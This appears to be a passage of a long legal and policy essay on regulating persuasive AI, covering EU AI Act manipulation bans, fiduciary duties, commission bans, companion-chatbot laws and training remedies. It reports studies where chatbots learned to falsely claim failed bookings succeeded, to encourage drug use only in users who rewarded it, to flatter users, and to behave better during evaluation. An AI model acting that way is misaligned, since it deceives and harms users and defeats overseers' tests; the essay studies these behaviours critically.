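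The imbalance in these examples is in the power to refuse. A worker may fully understand a request and still be afraid to refuse it. The vacuum-cleaner buyer can refuse the chatbot without penalty but may not be able to judge its influence. A regulator could argue that a large enough gap in persuasive ability is also a clear imbalance, but the wording leaves this open. The rule also covers only consent to the use of data, so it would not cancel a purchase.

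The law on medical research goes further, since researchers aim to gain knowledge, not to benefit the participant. Bard, in *AI's Ability to Manipulate Decision Making Requires a Moratorium on Its Use*, explains that American rules for federally regulated research forbid undue influence in recruitment, and participants cannot waive this protection. Ethics boards must approve the recruitment materials in advance. Bard argues that persuasive AI makes this review impossible because it can adapt what it says to each person, and could, for example, appear to one candidate as a prominent scientist and to another as a film star. Bard therefore wants the United States to ban persuasive AI from the consent process until researchers know how to control the danger. A board could presumably still approve an AI that read out a fixed text and answered questions from a fixed list.

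Persuasive AI would enter a legal system that already has trouble with consent. Levinson and Pozen describe a "crisis of consent" in American contracts, sexual relations, employment, criminal punishment and even treaties, by which they mean a loss of confidence that consent can play the role the law gives it. The causes include changes in the world, such as rising inequality, and changes in what people know. Behavioural economics, for example, made it harder to believe that people choose as carefully as the law assumes.

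The standard for valid consent should not be set too high, because people have always agreed to things under influences they could not judge, including charm, grief and clever salesmen. If courts cancelled every such agreement, they would cancel many marriages and mortgages. Under the doctrine of undue influence, courts avoid this by considering the relationship between the parties and the size of the transaction. A rule for AI systems would probably need a similar approach.

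Levinson and Pozen set out four responses to the crisis: lawmakers can accept weaker consent, stop relying on consent, tighten the rules that protect it, or change the conditions in which people give it. Levinson and Pozen expect that tightening the rules alone will usually fail to protect vulnerable people. For the vacuum-cleaner chatbot, tighter rules might require a plainer form and a second click to confirm, while changing the conditions might mean barring the manufacturer from paying for the recommendation.

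## What can the law forbid or require whatever users agree to?

A ban on paying for recommendations would protect the vacuum-cleaner buyer without requiring her to judge anything, and lawmakers could prevent her from waiving that protection. Rules that people cannot waive are common. Workers cannot agree to earn less than the minimum wage, and patients cannot authorize an unlicensed surgeon to operate. The broadest rule of this kind for persuasive AI is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which forbids certain practices outright.

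### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) forbids anyone to sell or use an AI system that causes significant harm by distorting people's behaviour through subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Article 5(1)(b) forbids systems that do such harm by exploiting a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both bans also apply if the harm is only reasonably likely. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than twice the maximum for omitting a notice under Article 50.

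The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four conditions for the first ban, all of which an authority must establish. Someone must have sold or used an AI system. The system must use one of the three kinds of technique. The technique must materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Because the fines are high, the Commission wants authorities to read the bans narrowly, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what they mean.

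The drafters seem to have foreseen part of the collapse argument. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act's preamble extends the ban to techniques that people notice but cannot resist. The European Commission also accepts, in a footnote, that a properly labelled chatbot or deepfake may still distort behaviour badly enough to break the law. A "Sponsored" label would therefore not be a complete defence.

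Article 5(1)(a) also has no exception for users who consent. Parliament and governments did write one into the newest ban in the same article. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual images of an identifiable person. According to the text quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), the ban applies to images of an adult only if that person has not explicitly consented.

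Consent still affects what the manipulation ban covers, because it is part of how manipulation is defined. The European Commission says, for example, that an app that uses subliminal techniques to teach a foreign language is not manipulative if it is open about them and users freely agree. That seems right for language lessons, but it lets an operator accused of manipulation cite the user's agreement as evidence that it was only persuading her.

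### A tired borrower and some true statements

Suppose a nurse tells her AI assistant at lunchtime that she needs €6,000 for a new boiler. The assistant's operator earns a commission from one lender. The assistant waits until eleven that night, after her double shift, to recommend that lender's loan, because its records show she accepts suggestions more readily when exhausted. It tells her, truthfully, that the money would arrive the next day and that she would pay €18 a month less than at her credit union.

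For a loan of *L* at monthly interest rate *r* over *n* months, the monthly payment is *L* × *r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*). That gives:

| | Recommended loan | Credit union's loan |
|---|---|---|
| Interest per month | 2% | 0.75% |
| Length | 5 years | 3 years |
| Monthly payment | €173 | €191 |
| Total repaid | €10,356 | €6,869 |

She would pay €18 less each month but almost €3,500 more overall. The lender's credit form states the total, as the law requires, and she signs it.

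An authority could probably show that the assistant used a forbidden technique. The assistant's statements were true, but the European Commission notes that under EU consumer law, accurate information can still mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the decision. The Commission also says manipulative techniques typically exploit biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors", and late-night exhaustion seems to be one of these. The company need not have intended the manipulation, because the ban covers a system that learned to manipulate from its training data or from the feedback used to train it. However, the Commission would excuse behaviour that is "merely incidental" if the provider had taken proper precautions. Nothing in the nurse's conversation would look odd, so investigators would need thousands of conversations to show that the assistant tends to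 bring up loans when people are tired.

They would also have to show that the assistant changed her decision. The easiest way is to compare groups. If 30 percent of similar borrowers take the loan after talking to this assistant and 12 percent do after talking to a neutral one, then 18 of every 30 who took it would not have done so with the neutral assistant, assuming that this one put nobody off. The comparison cannot show whether the nurse is one of the 18. This hardly matters to an authority, because the European Commission asks only whether the technique is likely to distort the behaviour of an average member of the group. If a system tailors its influence so closely to each person that the average is uninformative, the authority may look at individuals instead.

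The hardest thing for the authority to prove is that the assistant substantially reduced her ability to make an informed decision. A bad decision does not prove this. The form showed her the true monthly payment and the total. Some borrowers on tight budgets would sensibly choose the lower payment, and the operator would say that she was one of them.

The Commission says that an informed decision requires people to understand the options, the risks and benefits, and "the possible effects of the AI system on their behaviour". Taken literally, this means that nobody dealing with a superhuman persuader could make an informed decision, since even the operator may not know those effects. Every significant purchase would then count as impaired, and a system's legality would depend almost entirely on the harm it did. If courts instead ask only whether the user received the facts, a system that sticks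 to true statements will nearly always escape the ban. The ban protects users without their having to detect or refuse anything, but the authority must still ask how well a user could have judged with the right information, which is the ability that users lack according to the collapse argument.

Researchers could measure the impairment without knowing what any borrower was thinking. They would give some borrowers a plain table of both loans and others the assistant, and randomly vary which loan is cheaper and which one the assistant promotes. If most people with the table choose the cheaper loan, while people with the assistant choose whichever loan it promotes, the assistant has impaired their decisions. Greubel and colleagues' experiment with investment funds came close to this design. A regulator would have to accept evidence about other people as proof, but the guidelines allow it to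 rely on scientific methods and on the system's known effects in real life.

Whether the extra €3,500 is "significant harm" depends on her circumstances. The European Commission lists severity, duration, reversibility, the number of people affected and their vulnerability as factors, but gives no amount. It says the effects on individuals should be "always material and significant in each case". An assistant that led ten million buyers to overpay by €40 each would cost them €400 million, but the ban apparently would not cover it because no single buyer lost much, and most vacuum-cleaner sales would not be covered for the same reason.

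The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, Article 5(1)(b), would make the nurse's case easier in one way. It does not mention the ability to make an informed decision, because the legislators assumed that the people it protects are already less able to make one. But it covers few vulnerabilities. The European Commission accepts that over-indebtedness may count as a specific economic situation. It excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, and would presumably exclude tiredness for the same reason. If the nurse were already deep in debt and the assistant had targeted her for that, this ban would be the better basis for her case.

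### Enforcement so far

Article 5 has applied since February 2025, but authorities could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. In May 2026, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) said that there was still no practical experience with the bans. It marked addictive design, AI companions and the meaning of "significant financial harm" for further monitoring. According to the European Commission's August announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office supervises assistants that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and national authorities supervise most others. If the nurse's bank had built its assistant on another company's model, her complaint would therefore go to a national authority, provided her country had appointed one.

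The first test of the Act's enforcement concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked outside organisations, not persuasion, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). No authority appears to have decided a manipulation case by early December 2026, so the borrower's chances have to be judged from the Act's text.

She might do better under ordinary consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 doesn't require significant harm, so it can cover the vacuum cleaner as well as the loan. The AI Act took its phrase about appreciably impairing an informed decision from this directive, so the same difficulty of proof arises here. But the directive also blacklists more than thirty practices as always unfair, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. For these, an authority only has to prove what the trader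 did, not how it affected the customer's thinking.

### Should an assistant owe its users loyalty?

The law can also regulate the relationship between a company and its users. A fiduciary is someone who must put another person's interests first, as a lawyer must for a client or a trustee for a beneficiary. The Yale law professor Jack Balkin (2016) argued in *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* that some online companies should have similar duties. People have to tell lawyers and doctors sensitive things, depend on their expertise and cannot easily check their work, and much the same is true of users of search engines and social networks. Balkin would let these companies make money from users' data but forbid them to use it against the people who trusted them. In an essay with Jonathan Zittrain, he gave the example of a map service that recommends a route to the airport as the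 best one because it passes a restaurant that paid for the detour.

Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog (2021) proposed a stricter version in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*. A company that invites people's trust could not use their data or design its products in ways that conflict with their best interests. They later added duties for the situations where betrayal is most likely, including one on how companies influence people. The nurse's assistant would probably breach Balkin's version because it exploited her exhaustion. Under Richards and Hartzog's, the company might already have been in breach when it designed an assistant that earned more from worse loans.

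In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company cannot be loyal to both its users and its shareholders. Directors of an American company already owe loyalty to the company and its shareholders, who profit when users stay longer and buy more. Khan and Pozen compared such a company to a doctor who earns most of her income by letting other firms market things to her patients. They argued that either a duty of loyalty to users would wreck the business, in which case it would be more honest to ban the business model, or courts would weaken the duty until it changed very little. They also worried that a reassuring word like "fiduciary" would distract lawmakers from stronger measures.

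Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when it costs shareholders money, so a legal duty to users would come first. That answers the legal point. Laws against polluting rivers also override shareholders' interests, but inspectors can enforce them by testing the water. Disloyal advice is harder to detect because it looks much like loyal advice, and a company under constant pressure to earn more from each conversation will drift towards the kinds of disloyalty nobody can detect. Khan and Pozen's objection is therefore most serious where breaches are hard to find.

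Another weakness of fiduciary law is that the people it protects can waive some of that protection. A client can normally agree to a lawyer's conflict of interest after full disclosure. If users could do the same, the assistant would only have to persuade them to agree, so this weakness matters more for persuasive AI than for most businesses. Lawmakers would have to bar users from waiving the central part of the duty.

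### Detecting disloyal advice

A court could test the assistant for disloyalty by running it again. Disloyalty would be hard to find by reading the assistant's advice or asking for its reasons. An investigator could ask it for recommendations for 1,000 fictional borrowers, first with the lender's commission in place and then for the same borrowers without it. If the assistant recommends the lender to 620 borrowers in the first run and 410 in the second, the commission added about 210 recommendations. The investigator would repeat each request several times, because a model's answers vary by chance. No court can do this with a human broker, who would remember the first interview and know the reason for the second.

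The test works only if the investigator can remove the commission. If the preference comes from the assistant's training, there may be no neutral version of the assistant for comparison. The investigator could still check its recommendations against the cheapest suitable loan. A similar check is possible for vacuum cleaners, but not for advice about a marriage. Fictional borrowers would also lack the months of history from which the assistant learned when the nurse was tired, so a regulator would need records of real conversations too.

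Companies can cheat in tests, as Volkswagen did when its engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust until the test ended. An AI system might also behave better during tests without anyone telling it to. The European Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that suspends bad behaviour while under evaluation.

English judges faced a similar problem of proof in *Keech v Sandford* (1726). A trustee held the lease of a market for a child. When the landlord refused to renew it for the child, the trustee took it for himself. The Lord Chancellor made him give up the lease and its profits, even though he had apparently done nothing dishonest. If trustees could profit in such cases, few would try very hard to renew a lease for the child, and no court could tell how hard they had tried. So the law forbade the conflict of interest itself.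 The same reasoning supports banning commissions on an assistant's advice, because finding a payment is much easier than showing how it affected a recommendation.

### Banning payment for advice

Financial regulators have done this for human advisers. Since 2011, American rules have forbidden lenders to pay loan officers more for arranging a mortgage on worse terms. The rules also forbid loan officers to steer borrowers towards the mortgage that earns the officer the most, unless it is in the borrower's interest. Britain banned commissions from product providers to retail investment advisers at the end of 2012. Borrowers and investors cannot waive these rules. Neither country's rules cover the nurse's boiler loan, but lawmakers could extend the idea to any assistant that gives personal recommendations.

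A law could ban paid steering without banning advertising. A manufacturer could still buy an ad beside the chatbot's reply, so long as the payment did not affect the reply. OpenAI promised this kind of separation when it announced advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, and a law would turn that promise into a duty the company could not drop.

The ban would end the commissions that pay for free advice. After the British ban, regulators worried that people with modest savings were going without advice because they did not want to pay a fee. A free chatbot might likewise get worse or disappear. The ban would also not cover a shop's assistant that favours the shop's own products, because nobody pays a commission. Most buyers probably expect such favouritism from a shop, but not from an assistant they use for everything.

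A rule can limit the damage when bad advice gets through. Under the EU's new consumer credit directive, which has applied since November 2026, a lender may grant a loan only if its assessment shows the borrower is likely to be able to repay. This rule applies however the borrower came to want the loan. It would not have helped the nurse, who can afford €173 a month, but it would stop some far more harmful loans.

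### Rules for companion chatbots

Several American states have passed laws on companion chatbots that rely heavily on notices. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators to remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Operators must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, similarly combines reminders to take a break with limits on sexual content for users the operator knows are minors. It also lets people sue without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*).

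An early version of the California bill would have restricted variable rewards, the kind of unpredictable reward that keeps people playing slot machines, but legislators removed that restriction before passing the bill. In October 2025 the governor vetoed a second bill, which would have allowed children to use companion chatbots only if the chatbots were not foreseeably capable of certain harms. He thought it might ban them for minors altogether. In both cases California kept the notice requirements but rejected the stronger limits on conduct.

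Other proposals forbid specific behaviour. A Washington State bill introduced in January 2026 would require operators to keep chatbots from using certain techniques on minors, such as prompting a child to return for emotional support or praising them excessively to prolong use. Emotional pressure on users who are trying to leave would be a good candidate for a similar ban covering adults. Julian De Freitas and colleagues found in 2025 that popular companion apps answered more than a third of users' goodbyes with guilt, neediness or some other tactic to keep the user talking. An inspector can see such tactics in a transcript without knowing how the user felt. The blacklist in EU consumer law already forbids traders to tell customers that the trader's job will be at risk if they don't buy, and a companion app that says it will suffer if its user leaves makes much the same appeal.

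The EU has no specific law on AI companions, though the AI Act, privacy law and the Digital Services Act may each cover parts of the problem (Negreiro and Anaç, European Parliament research service, 2026). *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC and law students at Sciences Po, considers Article 5 of the AI Act of limited use against companions because nobody has defined the banned practices clearly enough. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their design creates. In August 2026 the EU made ChatGPT the first chatbot on its list of services under closer scrutiny, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

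A law that covers only products sold as companions may miss many of the conversations it is meant to cover. The *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026), written for Virginia's legislature, finds no meaningful policy distinction between "AI companions" and ordinary chatbots that people use for company. A ban on a practice avoids this problem because it can apply to any chatbot, however it is sold.

### Adjusting the pitch to the person's reactions

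A ban on real-time adjustment is harder to write, because adjustment can also help users. A good teacher who sees that a pupil is confused tries another explanation, and a chatbot that could not do the same would be of little use. The rule would have to identify which of a user's reactions a system may not use, and for what purpose.

The European Commission considers it manipulative for a system to secretly read shoppers' emotions and offer them a higher price when they are most likely to accept. Article 5 of the AI Act bans emotion recognition outright only in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. Elsewhere, an operator must tell people about it and meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The Act counts a system as emotion recognition only if it uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. These rules therefore cover an assistant that detects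 exhaustion in the nurse's voice, but not one that infers it from the time and what she writes, even though its inference may be just as accurate.

A narrower rule would forbid sellers of credit, insurance and similar products to use signs of fatigue, distress or loneliness to time or word an offer. Inspectors could check compliance by comparing the offers made to the same fictional customer at noon and at midnight. A company could still train a system that finds other signals of the same weakness, so inspectors would have to examine the pattern of results as well as the list of inputs.

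The rules differ in how much they leave to the person:

| Rule | Main requirement | What she must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50 of the AI Act | Notice that she is dealing with an AI | Judge the advice |
| New York's companion law | Repeated notices and a procedure for suicidal users | Judge the relationship, except in a crisis |
| California's SB 243 | The same, with some limits on content for minors | Judge the relationship, if she is an adult |
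| Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act | No seriously harmful manipulation | Nothing, but an authority must show that her judgement suffered |
| EU blacklist of unfair practices | No use of the listed practices | Nothing |
| American mortgage rule | No extra pay for worse terms | Nothing about the officer's motives |

### Do unwaivable rules override people's choices?

An adult might object that these rules treat her like a child. If she understands that her free assistant earns commissions and still prefers it to paying for an honest one, it is not obvious why the state should stop her.

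Product safety law routinely overrides such choices. Nobody can buy a new car without seat belts at a discount, even if they fully understand the risk. Hardly anyone minds, partly because few people have the time or knowledge to inspect a car, and partly because the rule leaves them free to drive wherever they like. A ban on paid steering would similarly leave the nurse free to take the expensive loan, and even to ask for it by name. She would lose only the option of hearing about it from an adviser paid by the lender.

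Another reason to make a protection unwaivable, which does not apply to seat belts, is that the AI systems most able to harm users would also be the most able to persuade them to waive it. An unwaivable rule keeps the choice people make before the conversation starts from being overridden by one the system later talks them into.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin (2000) gives another answer in her work on unconscionable contracts, which are so unfair that courts refuse to enforce them. A court can refuse because it won't help the stronger party take advantage of the weaker one, without claiming to know the weaker party's interests better than she does. A regulator could give the same reason for forbidding a commission on advice to an exhausted nurse.

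The objection is stronger when a rule removes what the person wants. Companies that make AI companions sell closeness, and Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026) quotes Character.AI's old slogan, "AI that feels alive". Some adults know exactly what an AI companion is, want one that says it misses them, and would find a colder one pointless. A ban on warmth would override their choice in a way that a ban on guilt-tripping them when they try to leave would not. Cohen's drinkers, who want an app to work on their habits, have a similar objection to any ban that covers a technique regardless of its purpose.

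Professional licensing shows how rules that users cannot waive can go wrong. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids companies to offer therapy by AI and lets licensed therapists use AI only for supporting tasks. Patients cannot waive this law, just as they cannot waive the requirement that a surgeon be licensed. It protects people from chatbots that pose as therapists, but someone who cannot afford a therapist may now get neither human nor AI therapy. Licensing also tends to raise prices and benefit existing licence holders, so therapists' support for such laws is weak evidence that patients benefit. Persuasion also lacks an agreed measure of safety like the one crash tests provide for cars. That is a good reason to start with rules about payments and specific practices, which an inspector can check, before trying to limit persuasive power.

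### When the persuasion is protected speech

Rules that limit what a chatbot may say face a constitutional obstacle in the United States. Under the Supreme Court's *Central Hudson* decision (1980), the government may freely ban misleading advertising. To restrict truthful advertising of a lawful product, it must show that the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Everything the nurse's assistant said about the loan was true, and the loan was legal.

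The most awkward precedent is *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). Drug companies were using records of doctors' prescriptions to tailor sales pitches to each doctor. Vermont restricted this practice, partly because the pitches were too effective. The Court struck the law down, saying that "the fear that speech might persuade provides no lawful basis for quieting it", but it left room for circumstances far from those in the case. The doctors were trained professionals facing human salespeople, and a lawyer could argue that a tired borrower facing a superhuman persuader is different enough. But no court has accepted that argument, and current systems would give it only partial support.

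Courts also have not decided whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. The parties later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question. Even if a model has no right to speak, the company behind it may have one, and users may have a right to receive its output.

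Balkin designed his proposal partly to deal with this problem. A lawyer who gives a client self-serving advice cannot plead freedom of speech, because the advice is part of a relationship of trust rather than public debate. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in 2018, when it refused to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection. It still accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that involves speech. Rules about money are probably safer, because a ban on commissions limits whom the lender may pay without restricting what the assistant may say. American mortgage regulators have had such a rule for fifteen years.

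The law cannot take this approach to most political persuasion. A campaign that runs a chatbot to argue for cheaper housing has no commission to forbid, and it may believe everything the chatbot says. American courts protect political speech more strongly than any other kind. The EU has more freedom to restrict it, but its rules on political advertising rely mainly on disclosure, along with limits on using sensitive personal data for targeting. A voter talking to a superhuman political persuader would therefore have much less legal protection than a borrower, though the company that built the system might limit what it does.

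## Can AI systems be built so that users need not resist them?

A developer can limit a chatbot's influence before anyone uses it. The developer can change which behavior training rewards, restrict how much the chatbot says and remembers, train it to follow rules about manipulation, or hold back a version that fails a test. These limits could protect the vacuum-cleaner buyer without her having to notice or judge anything.

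### How training for approval teaches influence

Developers train a language model to predict text, then adjust it with feedback. The model writes several replies to a request, each reply gets a score, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The scores come from people, or from a "reward model" that predicts which replies people would prefer.

A person rates a reply only after reading it, when it may already have changed her mood, her beliefs and her idea of a good answer. A chatbot can therefore get a high rating by solving her problem or by convincing her that it has. Training reinforces whatever got the rating, so it can produce a chatbot that manipulates people even if nobody at the company wanted one.

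Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, produced this effect on purpose. They took small safety-trained models and trained them further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book travel with a tool that returned an error. Users could not see the error and tended to rate the chatbot badly if it admitted one, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it well for agreeing, so it learned to encourage them.

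Even when only 2 percent of the simulated users rewarded the encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. The researchers had designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows how such feedback affects a model during training, but does not measure how often real people give it.

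Real feedback had a milder effect in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT flatter users, validate their doubts and urge them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It began withdrawing the update three days later.

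*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when training on preferences makes a model agree with users' mistakes more often. In its idealised account, training multiplies each reply's probability by *e*^(β*r*), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here *r* is the reply's reward and β is how hard training pushes towards reward.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and before this training the model agrees with it 30 percent of the time. The reward model gives 1 point for agreeing and 0 for correcting the user. If β is 1, the model will now agree this often:

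0.3*e* / (0.3*e* + 0.7) = 0.54

If β is 2, the model will agree with the mistake 76 percent of the time. If the extra point goes to corrections instead, agreement falls to 14 percent when β is 1. Training strengthens a tendency the model already has, so a model that never agreed with the mistake would not start agreeing with it.

To test whether reward models favour agreement over accuracy, Shapira and colleagues generated 64 replies that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, for each of many factual questions. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, so they favoured the corrections on most questions. However, these questions had answers that someone could look up, and a reward model has less basis for scoring replies when a user asks whether her husband is being unreasonable.

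Some companies openly train AI for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how Meta tuned the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions. In week-long trials, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement, and the largest gain in how much active users engaged was 19.4 percent. The main reward came from paid annotators who ranked replies by how engaging they were. Meta also predicted whether a user would write back within ten minutes, but used this only to select training examples.

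In 70.7 percent of comparisons on real users' conversations, Meta's reward model scored one version's replies higher than the previous version's, yet engagement among active users fell by 2.9 percent. Meta concluded that the new version had learned to score well with the reward model instead of pleasing people, and it now treats a rate above 65 percent as a warning. This safeguard protects engagement from a faulty reward model, but it does not address engagement that harms users, because someone who keeps typing when her AI companion begs her to stay would still count as a success.

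### Taking away the reward for changing people

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent manipulation by having a second model find harmful conversations and remove them from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter missed many of these conversations because a remark about the weather looks harmless.

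Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from replies that agree with a user's mistake. In the example above, a penalty of 1 point would exactly offset the extra reward for agreeing, so training would leave agreement at 30 percent rather than reduce it. The penalty also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, but a reply can support a mistake just by leaving out the main objection.

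A more ambitious approach is to change how much the system gains from influencing the user. Two proposals for this came from research on recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that people see.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use records of past choices to predict how a new recommender would change people's preferences. They compare the predicted change with changes they consider fairly safe, such as no change, or the change that would follow if people saw items at random. The recommender then gets a higher reward for showing items that people would also have liked under those safer preferences.

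In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement. The items it led users to choose scored −0.08 when judged by the users' original preferences. Training with the penalty raised that score to 6.21 but lowered engagement to 5.28, a drop of about 30 percent that few real companies would accept voluntarily.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes excluding from training any reward that an agent gains by changing a protected part of the world. In its example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns 1 point by taking a long path and 10 by taking a short one, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river to earn the 10 points.

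Farquhar and colleagues instead calculate the reward as if the person had stayed on the path whatever the agent did. Pushing the person then earns the agent no extra reward, so it takes the long way round. If the person falls in by accident, the agent still takes the short path. The person's position could represent a user's beliefs, which the system can respond to but gains no reward by changing.

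Both ideas can be applied to a chatbot that a woman asks for help with an apology to her sister. It could send a good draft, or a slightly weaker draft with a remark that she seems to be the only person in her family who makes an effort. She would rate the good draft 8 and the flattering reply 7. If it sends the good draft, her conversations over the next month earn it another 20 points. If it sends the flattering reply, she relies on it more and those conversations earn 30, though they would have earned only 15 by her original preferences.

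| What training counts | Good draft | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| All her approval | 8 + 20 = 28 | 7 + 30 = 37 |
| All her approval, minus what comes from changed preferences | 28 − 0 = 28 | 37 − 15 = 22 |
| Her approval as if the reply had not changed her | 8 + 20 = 28 | 7 + 20 = 27 |

Ordinary training favours flattery, but both remedies make it favour the good draft. If the penalty were less than 60 percent of those 15 points, though, training would still favour flattery. Ignoring the change requires no penalty, but the developer has to estimate how the user would have behaved without reading the reply.

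Suppose the flattery also pleases her immediately, so she rates that reply 9. It would then earn 29 points under the last rule and beat the good draft, because the rule removes only the later effects of changing her. Any change between reading the reply and rating it still counts. A developer could have someone else rate the reply, since a stranger has less reason to enjoy a compliment to her. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also grades the answer, but did not test this.

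Removing an AI system's incentive to influence users may not stop it from influencing them either. Farquhar and colleagues tried their method on a simulated recommender whose users came to like whatever they saw. The method slowed the change in users' preferences but did not stop it, and even random recommendations caused some change. A chatbot with no incentive to make people dependent could still do so just by being useful every day.

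If training ignored every effect that runs through a user's beliefs, an AI tutor would get no credit for teaching, because teaching changes what a pupil believes. Developers would therefore have to decide which beliefs to protect, perhaps a pupil's view of her family but not her understanding of fractions. Farquhar and colleagues call this a complicated ethical decision, and it seems unwise to leave it to a company that profits from the answer.

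### Limiting what a chatbot can say, remember and know

A developer can also restrict how a chatbot persuades without changing its aims. The best evidence is from Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that limiting an AI's speed and message length erased its lead over coached debaters.

An inspector can check a limit on length and speed from a log of messages without deciding whether anything in them was manipulative. The limit also works on persuasion that relies entirely on facts, which a filter for flattery or false urgency would miss.

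But the cap cuts useful facts along with misleading ones. A patient who takes eight medicines and asks which ones interact is asking about 28 pairs. The restricted AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation, so at that rate it would leave more than half the pairs unmentioned. The cap would also make the choice of facts more important. A chatbot limited to three points about a vacuum cleaner can choose three that favour the sponsor, and the buyer may never hear the unfavourable ones.

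The cap also protects people less when they talk to the same system repeatedly. Three restricted conversations would contain about as many claims as one unrestricted conversation, so a companion chatbot that someone talks to every evening would soon make up the difference. A cap would protect people best in short encounters that the persuader starts, such as a campaign's text messages, and makes least sense when the user has asked for detail. A sensible rule might limit what a chatbot volunteers on behalf of a sponsor but let users ask for as much detail as they want.

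Limits on memory and personal data address gradual influence. El-Sayed and colleagues point out that long interactions let an AI persuade people in small steps they may not notice. An assistant that forgets each conversation cannot use it to plan the next step. OpenAI also found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so in general.

Personal data has added little to persuasion in experiments so far, so removing it might do little for the average user. The stronger reason to limit it is to protect vulnerable minorities, like the 2 percent in Williams and colleagues' simulation, whom the model could target only because it had clues about who they were. But people also reveal such clues in conversation. A woman who writes that she hasn't slept for two days has given the chatbot enough information to target her.

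An assistant without memory would also have to ask about the child's asthma every time, or it would fail to ask and recommend something dangerous. Separating the uses of memory would be better than abolishing it. The nurse's assistant could keep her shift times for setting reminders, while a second system, without access to those times, chose which loans to show her and when. An auditor would then only have to check what data reached the second system. The separation would fail if the first system could pass on a summary, such as "prefers offers late in the evening".

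### Rules of conduct trained into models

Developers also write down how a model should behave and train it to comply. For example, in *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to be helpful while avoiding actions that are unsafe, unethical or deceptive.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude says that the line between manipulation and legitimate influence can be hard to draw, and that it will matter more as AI gains advantages over people in knowledge and reasoning. As a rule of thumb, Claude should see a "red flag for manipulation" if it is influencing someone in a way it would not feel comfortable sharing, or in a way it expects would upset the person if they found out.

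This is a kind of notice standard that the model applies to itself. The model predicts how the buyer would react if she were told about an influence, and drops the influence if she would react badly. She doesn't have to read a label or judge an argument, and she can't get tired of notices because she sees none. The model can also apply the test to a single sentence, whereas an operator can only describe a chatbot's behaviour in general.

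The test would catch some manipulation that consists entirely of true statements. For example, the buyer would probably be annoyed to learn that the chatbot had withheld the reasons for choosing a rival vacuum cleaner. The test would miss influence that people don't mind, even if the model predicted their reactions correctly. Few people would be upset to hear "I gave you a lot of facts because facts are persuasive", although false claims seem to persuade about as well as true ones. Most of the people who had kept their sponsored books still kept them after learning how the chatbot had promoted them.

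The test also depends on the model having an accurate account of its own behavior. Williams and colleagues let one of their trained models write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user, even where the researchers had made that very hard to argue. They call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", after reinforcement learning, their training method. Such written reasoning may not show how a model reaches its answer. But a model that sincerely reported these justifications would be comfortable sharing them, so it would pass the test even while encouraging someone to take drugs.

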